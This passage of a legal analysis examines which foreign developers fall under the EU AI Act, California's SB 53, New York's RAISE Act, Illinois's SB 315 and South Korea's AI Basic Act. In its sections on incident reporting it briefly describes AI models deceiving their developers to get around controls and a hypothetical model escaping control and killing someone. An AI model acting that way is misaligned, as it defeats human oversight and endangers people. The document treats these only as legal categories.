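In one of Pistillo's examples, the use of output in the Union comes close to triggering the model duties on its own. A foreign developer runs an AI system abroad to automate its research and shares the results with staff in the Union, who use them. Pistillo argues that Article 2(1)(c) could cover that system. To extend the argument to the model, he also needs recital 97, which requires the developer to put the system into service. If the system runs only in Singapore, it is doubtful that the developer puts it into service in the Union. Article 2(6) may also exclude the system if its sole purpose is scientific research.

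Pistillo's argument therefore does not show that output alone is enough to trigger the model duties. If output alone were enough, the words "in the Union" in Article 2(1)(a) would lose much of their effect for models. A developer that sells the output of its own model to European customers has a weaker case for being exempt from these duties, because the Commission could rely on its position on internal use.

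### Duties in force and duties postponed

A company covered by Article 2(1)(c) has only the duties that apply to its role and system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, changed many of these duties and their dates but not the wording of the clause.

| Duties for AI systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
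| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Transparency about chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

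Okoro and Radeljić treat important high-risk requirements as applicable since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them a few days before that date. Recital 22's own example therefore has little practical effect for now. A company in Manila that sends applicant rankings to Munich will not have to arrange human oversight, monitor the system or keep its logs until December 2027.

The bans already matter for outsourced work. If the company in Manila used AI to infer the Munich staff's emotions from recordings of their calls, and the employer used the results, the company could break the Act from abroad. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and its wording does not limit the ban to systems running in the Union.

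If "used" is read literally, the transparency rules would cover almost any provider of generative AI whose system produced a text or image that somebody then used in the Union. These rules require the provider to make sure that software can recognise the system's output as artificial. On the literal reading, the firm behind the Toronto writing software would have this duty once the report reached Berlin. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

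The transitional rules also work poorly for foreign systems. High-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the new start dates generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the date that counts is when the first unit reached the Union market. A ranking system that has only run in Manila may have no such date. It could therefore have to comply in December 2027, while an identical system sold in Munich a year earlier remained exempt. The legislature probably did not intend this difference, but the wording leaves it possible.

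### Breadth, enforcement and evasion

Critics can fairly object that a clause this wide is hard to enforce. An authority in Berlin will rarely know that a report came from an AI system in Toronto, let alone which firm built it. Foreign providers must appoint a representative before they make a high-risk system available on the Union market, but a company that sends only output may never make one available there. The authorities' power to withdraw a system from the market is also little threat to a company with no system there.

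The Omnibus strengthens enforcement against providers whose AI systems are built on a model developed within the same corporate group. The AI Office can investigate these systems, request information, order access to them and impose fines, but its inspectors may enter business premises and property only in the Union. After the Dutch fine in 2024, Clearview noted that it had no place of business in the Union and called the decision unenforceable.

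A narrower clause would be easier to evade. If the Act covered only direct contracts between European firms and foreign operators, the Munich manufacturer could order its rankings through a Canadian subsidiary, which would forward them. This is a good reason to cover indirect use, but not to cover output that reaches Europe by accident. A foreseeability test would cover the subsidiary arrangement and exclude most accidental cases.

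European customers may do more to enforce the clause than officials can. Okoro and Radeljić say that firms in the Union pass the Act's demands on to foreign suppliers through procurement questionnaires, audit rights and warranties. A supplier in Lagos may have to accept such terms to keep a European bank as a customer, even if the Act does not cover the supplier. Smaller suppliers can struggle to meet the terms if they depend on another company's system and cannot obtain its documentation. Okoro and Radeljić therefore recommend that the AI Office publish guidance specifically for organisations in third countries.

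## Whom California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has no counterpart to the EU's clauses on supply and output, and its definitions name no place. Any limit on its reach abroad must therefore come from constitutional law or from how California courts interpret statutes. The law, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026.

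### The definitions

To be a frontier developer, a company must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train its model. Because intention is enough, a company qualifies on the first day of a training run that it plans to take past the threshold, even if it never finishes or releases the model.

The definitions are less clear when two companies contribute to one model. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a London company uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The act counts the original training and later modifications together, so the fine-tuned model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to meet the frontier model threshold, and neither company has. On the most natural reading, the model is covered but nobody has duties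 for it. Business groups asked the Legislature to clarify who is responsible for modified models, but the final text has no separate rule for them.

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, from any country and any line of business. An affiliate is a person or company that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A frontier developer in Hangzhou with no sales is therefore large if its owner also controls a trading firm that took in $600 million last year.

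The third party to whom a developer deploys a model can be anywhere. Unlike the EU's definition of placing on the market, SB 53's definition of "deploy" does not require commercial activity. For example, a London developer that gives its model to a single university in Edinburgh for general use has deployed it.

### What the text leaves out

Sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code set out the developers' duties, and none of them contains a territorial condition in AGORA's copy of the act. The act refers to a place of business only in its whistleblower chapter, which lets an employee seek an injunction in a county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the person resides or transacts business. That provision governs where the employee may sue and does not limit who must comply. Read literally, SB 53 covers a developer that trains its models in Hangzhou,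 sells only in China and has never dealt with a Californian.

Several exceptions suggest that the drafters were thinking of American companies. A developer may redact its published documents to protect US national security or to comply with federal or state law, but the act does not mention foreign law. If the Chinese government forbade a disclosure, the Hangzhou developer would need another ground for redacting it, such as trade secrets. The act does not apply where it conflicts with a developer's contract with a US federal agency, but it makes no such exception for a contract with a British ministry. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard, but the act gives it no power to accept a report made under the EU AI Act.

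A foreign developer could argue from these gaps that the Legislature never considered foreign companies. The state could answer that the Legislature did not exempt them by failing to accommodate them, and that the act requires courts to construe it liberally.

### California's presumption against extraterritoriality

California courts apply their own version of this presumption to state statutes. The leading modern case is the California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011). Under its test, a California law does not govern "occurrences outside the state" unless the Legislature clearly expressed that intent or a court can reasonably infer it from the law's wording, purpose, subject or history.

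Three instructors who trained customers to use Oracle's software had sued the company for overtime. Two lived in Colorado and one in Arizona, and between 2001 and 2004 they worked 110, 74 and 20 days in California. The court held that California's overtime law applied to these nonresidents for the full days and weeks they worked in the state.

The instructors also claimed overtime for work in other states. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices, including violations of other laws. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters that the instructors were not entitled to overtime. The court held that this decision was not enough, because adopting a mistaken policy was not itself unlawful. It identified the failure to pay as the unlawful conduct and then asked where that had happened.

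The older cases that *Sullivan* cites fit this method. The court took the wording of the presumption from *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), which concerned compensation for a worker injured in Alaska. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (Baxter, 1999), investors alleged that a California company had manipulated its share price within the state. The court let them sue under California's securities law, and FindLaw notes that they could do so even if they had traded their shares outside the state. Later that year, in *Norwest Mortgage v. Superior Court*, an appeal court refused to apply California's unfair competition law to people living outside the state who were harmed by conduct outside it.

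California's presumption is easier to overcome than the federal one, because a court may infer the necessary intention from a statute's purpose. The state would point to the Legislature's finding that policymakers and the public need warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems. That concern extends to foreign models, since a model trained in Hangzhou can help someone attack Los Angeles as easily as one trained in San Francisco.

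This is a good argument for covering foreign models that Californians use, but a much weaker one for covering models that never reach the state. If a general aim of preventing harm were enough, almost any safety law would apply worldwide. The Legislature can also cover events elsewhere when it wants to. *Sullivan* cites California's workers' compensation law, which expressly covers people hired in the state and injured outside it.

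Many activities take place partly in California and partly elsewhere, and the presumption alone does not settle these cases. *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc* (Kruger, 2020) was such a case, about flight crews who worked across many states. The court concluded that the better question is "what kinds of state connections will suffice" to trigger the particular law, as quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Golden State boundaries*. For the rules on wage statements, the court asked whether the employee's principal place of work was in California, as Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* explains. Under this approach, each duty in SB 53 may need a different link to the state.

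### The California link for each duty

The table lists the links that a court would most plausibly accept for SB 53's main duties. The act does not state any of them.

| Duty | Who has it | Plausible California link |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on deployment | Every frontier developer | Someone in California gets access to the model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Californians use the developer's models, or its staff develop or use them there |
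| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | The harm occurs in California, or people there use the model |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | The developer addresses the statement to Californians or a state agency |
| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | The employee works mainly in California |

The link to California is clearest for transparency reports, because the duty to publish one arises when the developer makes a model available to somebody. A London company that sells API access to a customer in San Diego supplies the model to California, even if its servers are in Britain. *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) supports this view. There the California Supreme Court applied the state's call-recording restrictions to brokers in Georgia who spoke to clients in California, although it refused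 damages for past calls. *Sullivan* quotes *Kearney* for the general rule that a company must know and follow the law of each state where it chooses to do business.

If the London company released the model only in Britain, it would still meet the literal definition of deployment, but both the supply and the use would occur outside California. The presumption against extraterritoriality should exclude that release unless a court finds that the Legislature wanted a report on every frontier model in the world.

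Open weights make a developer's link to California harder to assess. If the Hangzhou laboratory puts its weights on a public website, anyone in California can copy them, and the definition of "deploy" expressly includes making a model available for copying. A court could treat a known Californian download as a sufficient link, or it could require some sign that the laboratory sought users there, since otherwise every public release would come under California law.

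For most foreign developers, complying would cost less than litigating this point. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also includes summaries of its risk assessments and of any work by outside evaluators. It can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

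A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, review it every year, and follow it. The London company would write its framework in London and publish it on a British website. If it skipped a test the framework promised, that breach would also occur in London.

If the company sells to Californians, the state can argue that the framework describes the safety of a product in use there. That link is probably sufficient for the models on sale, but the duty covers all the company's frontier models, including those Californians cannot use. A company with no Californian customers, staff or servers has a strong case that the duty does not apply to it at all. The separate duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use raises the same difficulty.

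**Incident reports.** A developer must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include loss of control over a model and theft of model weights, if either causes death or injury anywhere in the world. An incident also qualifies, even without injury, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

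If a model developed in Hangzhou caused deaths at a hospital in Sacramento, California would have an obvious interest in receiving a report. But if the model deceived engineers in Hangzhou and nobody in California had access to it, the incident's only link to the state would be the duty to report it.

The state could argue that this duty itself creates a link to California, because a developer that fails to report fails to deliver something due there. *Sullivan* gives this argument some support, because the court left open whether the unfair competition law might apply if Oracle had paid, or underpaid, the instructors' wages in California. But if requiring a report to be sent to California were enough, the Legislature could regulate anyone in the world that way, and the presumption against extraterritoriality would have little effect. A court would probably also look for a link between California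 and the incident or the model.

SB 53 gives developers more choice about where to report emergencies. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but the act does not say that the authority must be Californian. A London developer could presumably meet this duty by telling the British police, although it would still have to consider the separate report to California.

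SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A London company's false assurance has a clear link to California if it appears in sales material for Californian customers, but a much weaker one if it appears in an interview with a British newspaper, even if some Californians read the interview online.

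The act's whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employment cases such as *Ward* are the closest guide, and they suggest that coverage depends on where the employee works. Plaintiff Magazine gives the rule of thumb that California law does not protect people who never work in the state or do so only irregularly. Safety staff in Hangzhou and London would usually be unprotected, even if their employer sells its model in California.

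A London company with a safety team in San Francisco would have to give that team the act's whistleblower protections. These cover reports of dangers outside California, so a member of the team could warn the attorney general about a training run in Britain. But *Sullivan* suggests that the act would not cover an engineer in a San Francisco company's London office merely because her employer is based in California, even if she knows as much about a dangerous model as her colleagues at headquarters.

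### Evidence from the drafting and from SB 1047

The drafting record does little to settle whether the act covers foreign developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), does not discuss the question, though it lists R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, among its examples of modern frontier models. Business groups opposing the bill also cited DeepSeek, as proof that a small company could build a powerful model and that such a company could fall below a revenue threshold.

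These remarks show that legislators knew of foreign competitors, and the business groups seem to have assumed the bill could cover them. But the committee mentioned R1 to explain the technology, not to define the bill's scope. R1 also probably fell far short of SB 53's compute threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for the underlying model imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold.

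The vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated training more directly. According to the same analysis, it covered models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down. Under *Sullivan*, a London company that broke those rules during a training run in Britain could have argued that the violation occurred entirely outside California. SB 53's release duties are easier to connect to California because they can apply to models supplied there.

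SB 1047 would also have regulated some foreign developers through their suppliers, by requiring operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. A Hangzhou company renting chips in California would have faced that check even if it had no customers in the state. SB 53 dropped this requirement.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said in a 2024 open letter that SB 1047 would apply to developers doing business in California wherever they were located. That limit would be sensible for SB 53 too, but the act does not contain the phrase "doing business". A court would give little weight to one legislator's comment on an earlier bill.

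### Penalties and possible changes

SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers. The penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Under SB 1047, some penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, which would have been at least $10 million for a model above that bill's cost threshold.

A smaller London developer therefore has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general might try to use the unfair competition law, which covers violations of other statutes. That would raise the territorial problem again, because *Sullivan* held that the presumption against extraterritoriality applies to that law in full. Under the whistleblower chapter, by contrast, employees can bring their own claims against developers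 of any size and recover reasonable attorney's fees if they win.

SB 53 gives no California agency the power to decide by regulation which foreign developers the law covers. An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" starting in 2027, but the Legislature removed that power.

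SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the act covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both points matter for foreign companies, since California has few ways to check how much computing power a laboratory in Hangzhou used. The department could recommend a territorial limit, but the Legislature would have to enact it.

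## Whom New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions as California's SB 53 but adds a territorial clause that SB 53 lacks. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Illinois's SB 315 uses similar words for only one duty, filing a disclosure statement, so courts will have to work out how far its other duties extend.

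### From the December 2025 version to the final act

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Her signature depended on an agreement with lawmakers to amend the act, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the entire earlier text. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

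The December version of the RAISE Act regulated "large developers". A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes these as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's categories of frontier developers and large frontier developers, and its $500 million revenue threshold.

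Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties, which is true for start-ups. A London company that had spent $300 million on training and earned $40 million would have been a large developer under the December version. Under the final act, it has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it needs no safety framework and faces no civil penalties. The change can also add developers to the group. A Hangzhou laboratory that trained a frontier model for $60 million would have fallen below the earlier spending threshold, but it is now a large frontier developer if its parent group has enough revenue.

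The amendment also removed a rule on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the December version treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. A foreign laboratory could have fallen under the act by distilling an American model at a small fraction of the original cost. Under the final act, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, the same threshold that applies to other models.

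The December version of New York's law already contained the territorial clause. DLA Piper found it unclear whether any developer would be covered by New York's law but not California's, or the reverse. At least as the laws are worded, a Hangzhou laboratory with no American activity is one such developer, because it meets California's definitions but not New York's.

The final act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but only those in New York State. A university in Toronto that trained a frontier model for academic research would not be exempt. The act's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a laboratory inside a foreign ministry could argue that the act does not cover it. A state-owned company would have a weaker argument, because the definition includes corporations.

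### Developed, deployed or operating in New York

The words "in New York State" must apply to all three verbs. If they applied only to "operating", the clause would cover every frontier model, wherever it was developed.

The clause also applies to individual models rather than whole companies. If a London company has two frontier models and only one has a link to New York, the company has New York duties only for that one. But those duties can cover events abroad. If the model escaped the company's control and killed someone in Osaka, the company would have 72 hours to report the incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

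Suppose the London company trains its model in Britain but employs a research team in Manhattan. On a wide reading, any contribution the team makes to the model means the company developed it partly in New York. On a narrow reading, developing means training, because the act defines both frontier models and frontier developers in terms of training. The company would then have developed the model partly in New York only if the team ran or directed the training.

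The wide reading is stronger if the team writes the training code, because the clause includes models developed "in part" in the state, and writing that code is developing the model in any ordinary sense. It is weaker if the team only tests the model. The act's definition of "deploy" excludes access for "developing or evaluating" a model, which suggests that evaluation is separate from development. If the team's work counts as development, the act applies even if the company releases the model only in Britain.

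Under the wide reading of deployment, the act covers a model as soon as someone in New York can open an account and use its API. Under the narrow reading, the developer must provide the model to an actual user in New York. The act defines deploying as making a model "available" to a third party, and a product can be available before anyone buys it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise describes the act as covering developers that make their models available in New York. The choice of reading hardly matters for a company that markets its API across the United States, because New Yorkers will soon sign up, but it matters more for a company that advertises only in Japan and accepts foreign customers. If that company blocked New York users and one got around the block, it could fairly say that it had not made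 the model available there.

The London company's model may reach New York through another firm, such as a Texas company whose app has thousands of New York users. The clause does not specify who must deploy the model, so on the wide reading the app is enough to cover the London company. A narrower reading would count only the developer's own supply of the model in New York. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that merely use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. The narrower reading would therefore leave nobody with duties for a model in wide use in the state, which is a good reason to prefer the wide one.

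The word "operating" causes the most difficulty for open weights. If a bank downloads the Hangzhou laboratory's model and runs it on a server in Manhattan, the model is literally operating in New York. On the wide reading, the bank's choice would give the laboratory duties there. The wide reading would also bring a developer within the act if thieves ran its stolen weights in Queens. The narrow reading requires the developer, or someone acting for it, to operate the model. The disclosure rule in section 1428 supports the narrow reading, because it uses the same three verbs with the large frontier developer as their subject.

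The narrow reading of "operating" may not help the laboratory, because deploying includes making a model available for copying, and New Yorkers can use a public download page. The reading therefore matters mainly when the weights reached New York indirectly, for example through a customer in Singapore with a private licence.

Under either reading, the act covers a developer that runs its own model on New York servers. A Singapore company that serves French customers from rented servers in New York is therefore covered, even if no New Yorker uses its model. Moving to servers in New Jersey would remove that link to New York.

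| Facts | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A Manhattan team writes code for training in London | Covered | Covered only if the team runs or directs the training |
| A Manhattan team only tests the model | Doubtful | Not covered |
| New Yorkers can use the API, but none has signed up | Covered | Not covered |
| A Texas firm's app brings the model to New Yorkers | Covered | Not covered |
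| A stranger runs downloaded weights in Manhattan | Covered | Not covered, unless the public download counts as deployment |
| The developer serves French customers from New York servers | Covered | Covered |

### New York's presumption against extraterritoriality

New York courts presume that state law does not operate outside the state. In *Global Reins. Corp.-U.S. Branch v Equitas Ltd*, Chief Judge Lippman (2012) applied the presumption to the state's antitrust statute. The New York branch of a German reinsurer had bought coverage in the Lloyd's market in London. The Lloyd's underwriters later handed control of their older claims to a new company, Equitas, which allegedly drove a much harder bargain over payment. The branch sued, arguing that the arrangement had removed competition.

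The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the claim. The branch suffered its loss in New York only because it was located there, and the arrangement had no particular connection with the state. The court said the statute could apply to a purely foreign conspiracy only if there was "a very close nexus" between the conspiracy and injury to competition in New York.

This decision would not help a London company with New York subscribers, because the Legislature made deployment in the state a sufficient link. But it does support the narrow reading where the clause is ambiguous. The Hangzhou laboratory did not decide that the bank would run its model in Manhattan, just as Equitas did not decide where the reinsurer had its branch.

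The comparison has limits. British and European regulators had reviewed the Lloyd's plan without objecting, and the court called the case a rare one that tested the outer limits of both state and federal law. The court also reasoned that state antitrust law cannot reach foreign conduct that Congress has placed beyond federal antitrust law, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute that would set a similar limit. But the court did not rest its decision on that point, and would have required the close nexus to New York even if federal law had covered the conspiracy.

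New York's new office may settle some of these questions before a court does, because the final act lets it adopt rules to carry out the law. For example, it could explain when a model is "operating in part" in the state. A developer could challenge a rule that went beyond the act. California gave no agency a comparable power.

### The disclosure statement for large developers

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in whole or in part in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The developer does not need the office's approval for itself or its model, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

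New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes no exception for companies based elsewhere, so a foreign developer must file a statement if it does any of the three activities in the state. The statement must give the developer's principal place of business, each office in New York and three contacts. None of the contacts has to be in the United States, so New York may have nobody in the country to hold responsible. The EU, by contrast, requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union.

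The ownership rules could be harder to satisfy. A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. The threshold for publicly traded companies is 50%. If Chinese law prevented the Hangzhou laboratory from naming an investor, the act would give it no clear way to omit the name, because the right to redact covers the safety documents it publishes under section 1421 but not the disclosure statement.

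The wording of section 1428 may exempt some developers from filing even though the act covers their models. If the Texas firm's app is the only link to New York, the act covers the London company's model under the wide reading. But the London company could argue that it need not file because it does not itself deploy the model in New York. If that argument succeeded, the company would still owe the state a safety framework and incident reports without being registered there.

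After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a required statement and add the developer's unpaid share of costs. If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the disclosure statement among those documents.

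### SB 315's single territorial limit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the California and New York definitions, the act's definition of a frontier developer does not mention computing power that a developer "intends to use", so it is less certain that a company qualifies on the first day of a training run.

The act has no general scope clause. Section 18 requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and renew it every year, if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The other main duties have no such limit.

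| Duty in SB 315 | Who has it | Start | Territorial limit in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Activity in whole or in part in Illinois |
| Publish a transparency report on deployment | Every frontier developer | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | 1 January 2027 | None |
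| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | None |
| Commission an independent audit every year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | None |

Illinois could argue that the Legislature knew how to write a territorial limit and deliberately left it out elsewhere in the act. New York's law supports this argument because Illinois adopted its disclosure rule without its general territorial clause. A foreign developer could answer that the disclosure statement and fee support the administration of the whole act, so it would be strange for Illinois to require audits from companies that have no reason to register with the agency receiving the results.

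Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10, which includes the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on false statements about risk. The auditor must be competent and financially independent but does not have to be American, so a London company could hire a British firm and require it to work on the company's premises. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with any permitted redactions, and send a copy to the state. As in California, it may not redact information to comply with foreign law.

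### Illinois's test for conduct in the state

Illinois courts apply a stricter presumption than California courts do, giving a statute no effect outside the state unless its express provisions clearly show that the Legislature intended it. The leading case is *Avery v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (McMorrow, 2005). Policyholders from almost every state had sued State Farm, an insurer based in Illinois, over the parts it specified for car repairs. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned a $1.1 billion judgment, according to Mondaq.

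Part of the case concerned Illinois's Consumer Fraud Act. The Act applies if the circumstances of the disputed transaction occurred "primarily and substantially in Illinois", as the Illinois Appellate Court later quoted the test in *Landau v. CNA*. State Farm's headquarters in the state did not suffice for customers elsewhere. A federal court in Chicago applied the same test to a website customer in *Shaw v. Hyatt*. The court dismissed the claim because the overwhelming majority of the relevant events had happened outside Illinois, according to Internet Cases' *State consumer fraud action unavailable to nonresident website user*.

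The *Avery* test suits SB 315's duties poorly. The London company would write its framework in London and probably hold its audit there, so neither would occur primarily in Illinois. The same would be true of a company in San Francisco, and most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so under a strict application the audit duty would bind almost no one. A court would probably avoid that result, especially since *Avery* concerned private claims over individual transactions, whereas only the attorney general can sue for SB 315's civil penalties.

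A court could find a more workable limit in section 18 by holding that the audit and framework duties apply only to large developers that must file a disclosure statement. The London company would then need an audit if it sold its model in Chicago, while a Hangzhou laboratory with no activity in Illinois would not. This reading adds a condition that the Legislature did not write into section 10, but it fits the presumption better than worldwide coverage does and keeps the audit duty useful.

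A contract clause choosing Illinois law probably would not, alone, subject a foreign developer to SB 315. In *International Profit Associates v. Linus Alarm*, a business relied on such a clause to bring claims under the Consumer Fraud Act, but the other side argued that the contracts had been made and performed in Florida. The trial court dismissed the claims, and the Illinois Appellate Court affirmed.

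## Foreign providers under the laws of South Korea, China and Vietnam

The laws of South Korea, China and Vietnam address foreign companies more directly than those of New York and Illinois, which tie duties to activity inside the state. South Korea's law covers acts abroad that affect the country's market or users. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public on the mainland, and Vietnam's law covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in the country.

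### South Korea's effects test

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 4 extends the Act to activities abroad that affect the domestic market or users. 이 (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, writes in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that having no server or office in Korea does not exempt a company that offers a Korean-language service or earns revenue from Korean users.

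Article 4 of the AI Basic Act sets no minimum for the size or directness of the effect. Korea's competition law has a very similar clause. In a 2014 case about airlines that had fixed fuel surcharges on air cargo, the Supreme Court of Korea held that this clause covers conduct abroad only if the effect on the Korean market is direct, significant and reasonably foreseeable. If courts read the AI Basic Act the same way, it would cover the Singapore company once the company sold subscriptions in Seoul, but probably not if a Korean tourist used its service in Singapore. The company could plausibly argue that it was not covered if a customer in Osaka built the model into an app and sold the app to Koreans without warning it.

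The Act's definitions also limit whom it covers. It regulates "AI business operators". *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) divides these into those that develop and provide AI and those that provide products or services using somebody else's AI. Both groups must provide something, so the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on high-impact AI excludes companies that only use AI internally to develop products for their own business.

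The Act also distinguishes users, who receive AI products or services, from people whom AI only affects. If the Singapore company's AI agent damaged computers at a hospital in Busan, the hospital would not be a user. The government would have to show an effect on the Korean market, which is harder to do for a single attack than for a product on sale.

A chatbot provider's main duties are to tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI and to label its output. High-impact AI has further requirements, such as risk management and human oversight. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET English translation, 2025) defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including hiring, lending and medical devices.

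Article 32 also requires operators of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce safety risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The duty applies only to systems that are trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have a broad and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights. A developer above the US states' compute threshold could therefore still argue that the Korean duty does not apply to it.

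According to Park, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations as of spring 2026. The models that probably had were American, including Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26. Without Article 4, the safety duty would have applied to almost no developers.

### The Korean domestic representative

Article 36 requires a foreign operator with no address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of the four tests in the Act's enforcement decree. The EU similarly requires an authorised representative.

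| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won |
| Users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year | An average of 1 million a day |
| Earlier penalties | A fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order |

Summaries of the user test differ. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* gives the threshold as more than 1 million domestic users, without specifying a period. The lawyer 이 and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* both describe the figure as a daily average, which is much harder to reach than a monthly one.

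These thresholds only determine whether a company needs a representative, so a company below all of them still has the Act's other duties. IAPP overlooks this when it objects that the thresholds set an exceptionally high bar for applying the Act abroad and shield all but the largest technology companies. It also overlooks how low the AI revenue threshold is, at about $6.6 million on the International Trade Administration's conversion. Neither summary limits the revenue tests to sales in Korea, so a fairly small AI company with most of its customers elsewhere could need a representative.

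Exchange rates can also decide whether a company meets the revenue threshold, because companies convert foreign revenue into won at the previous year's average rate. The International Trade Administration puts 1 trillion won at $662 million, while The Korea Times' *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (2026) puts it at $751 million.

The representative submits the results of the safety work on the largest systems, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company comply with the high-impact rules, including by checking that documents are accurate and current. The representative can be a foreign national but needs to communicate well in Korean. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the breach as the company's own.

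The penalties are small, with a maximum fine under the Act of 30 million won. A company that fails to appoint a representative is fined 20 million won, or about $13,000, whether it is its first violation or its third. A developer that ignores the safety duty for the largest systems faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order from the ministry.

The duties already apply, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it generally defers investigations and fines. It makes exceptions for serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

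Anthropic was the only foreign company that had notified the ministry of a domestic representative, according to an August 2026 report, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026). The ministry planned to meet foreign AI companies before the end of the year and press them to formally appoint representatives.

### China's test of service to the public

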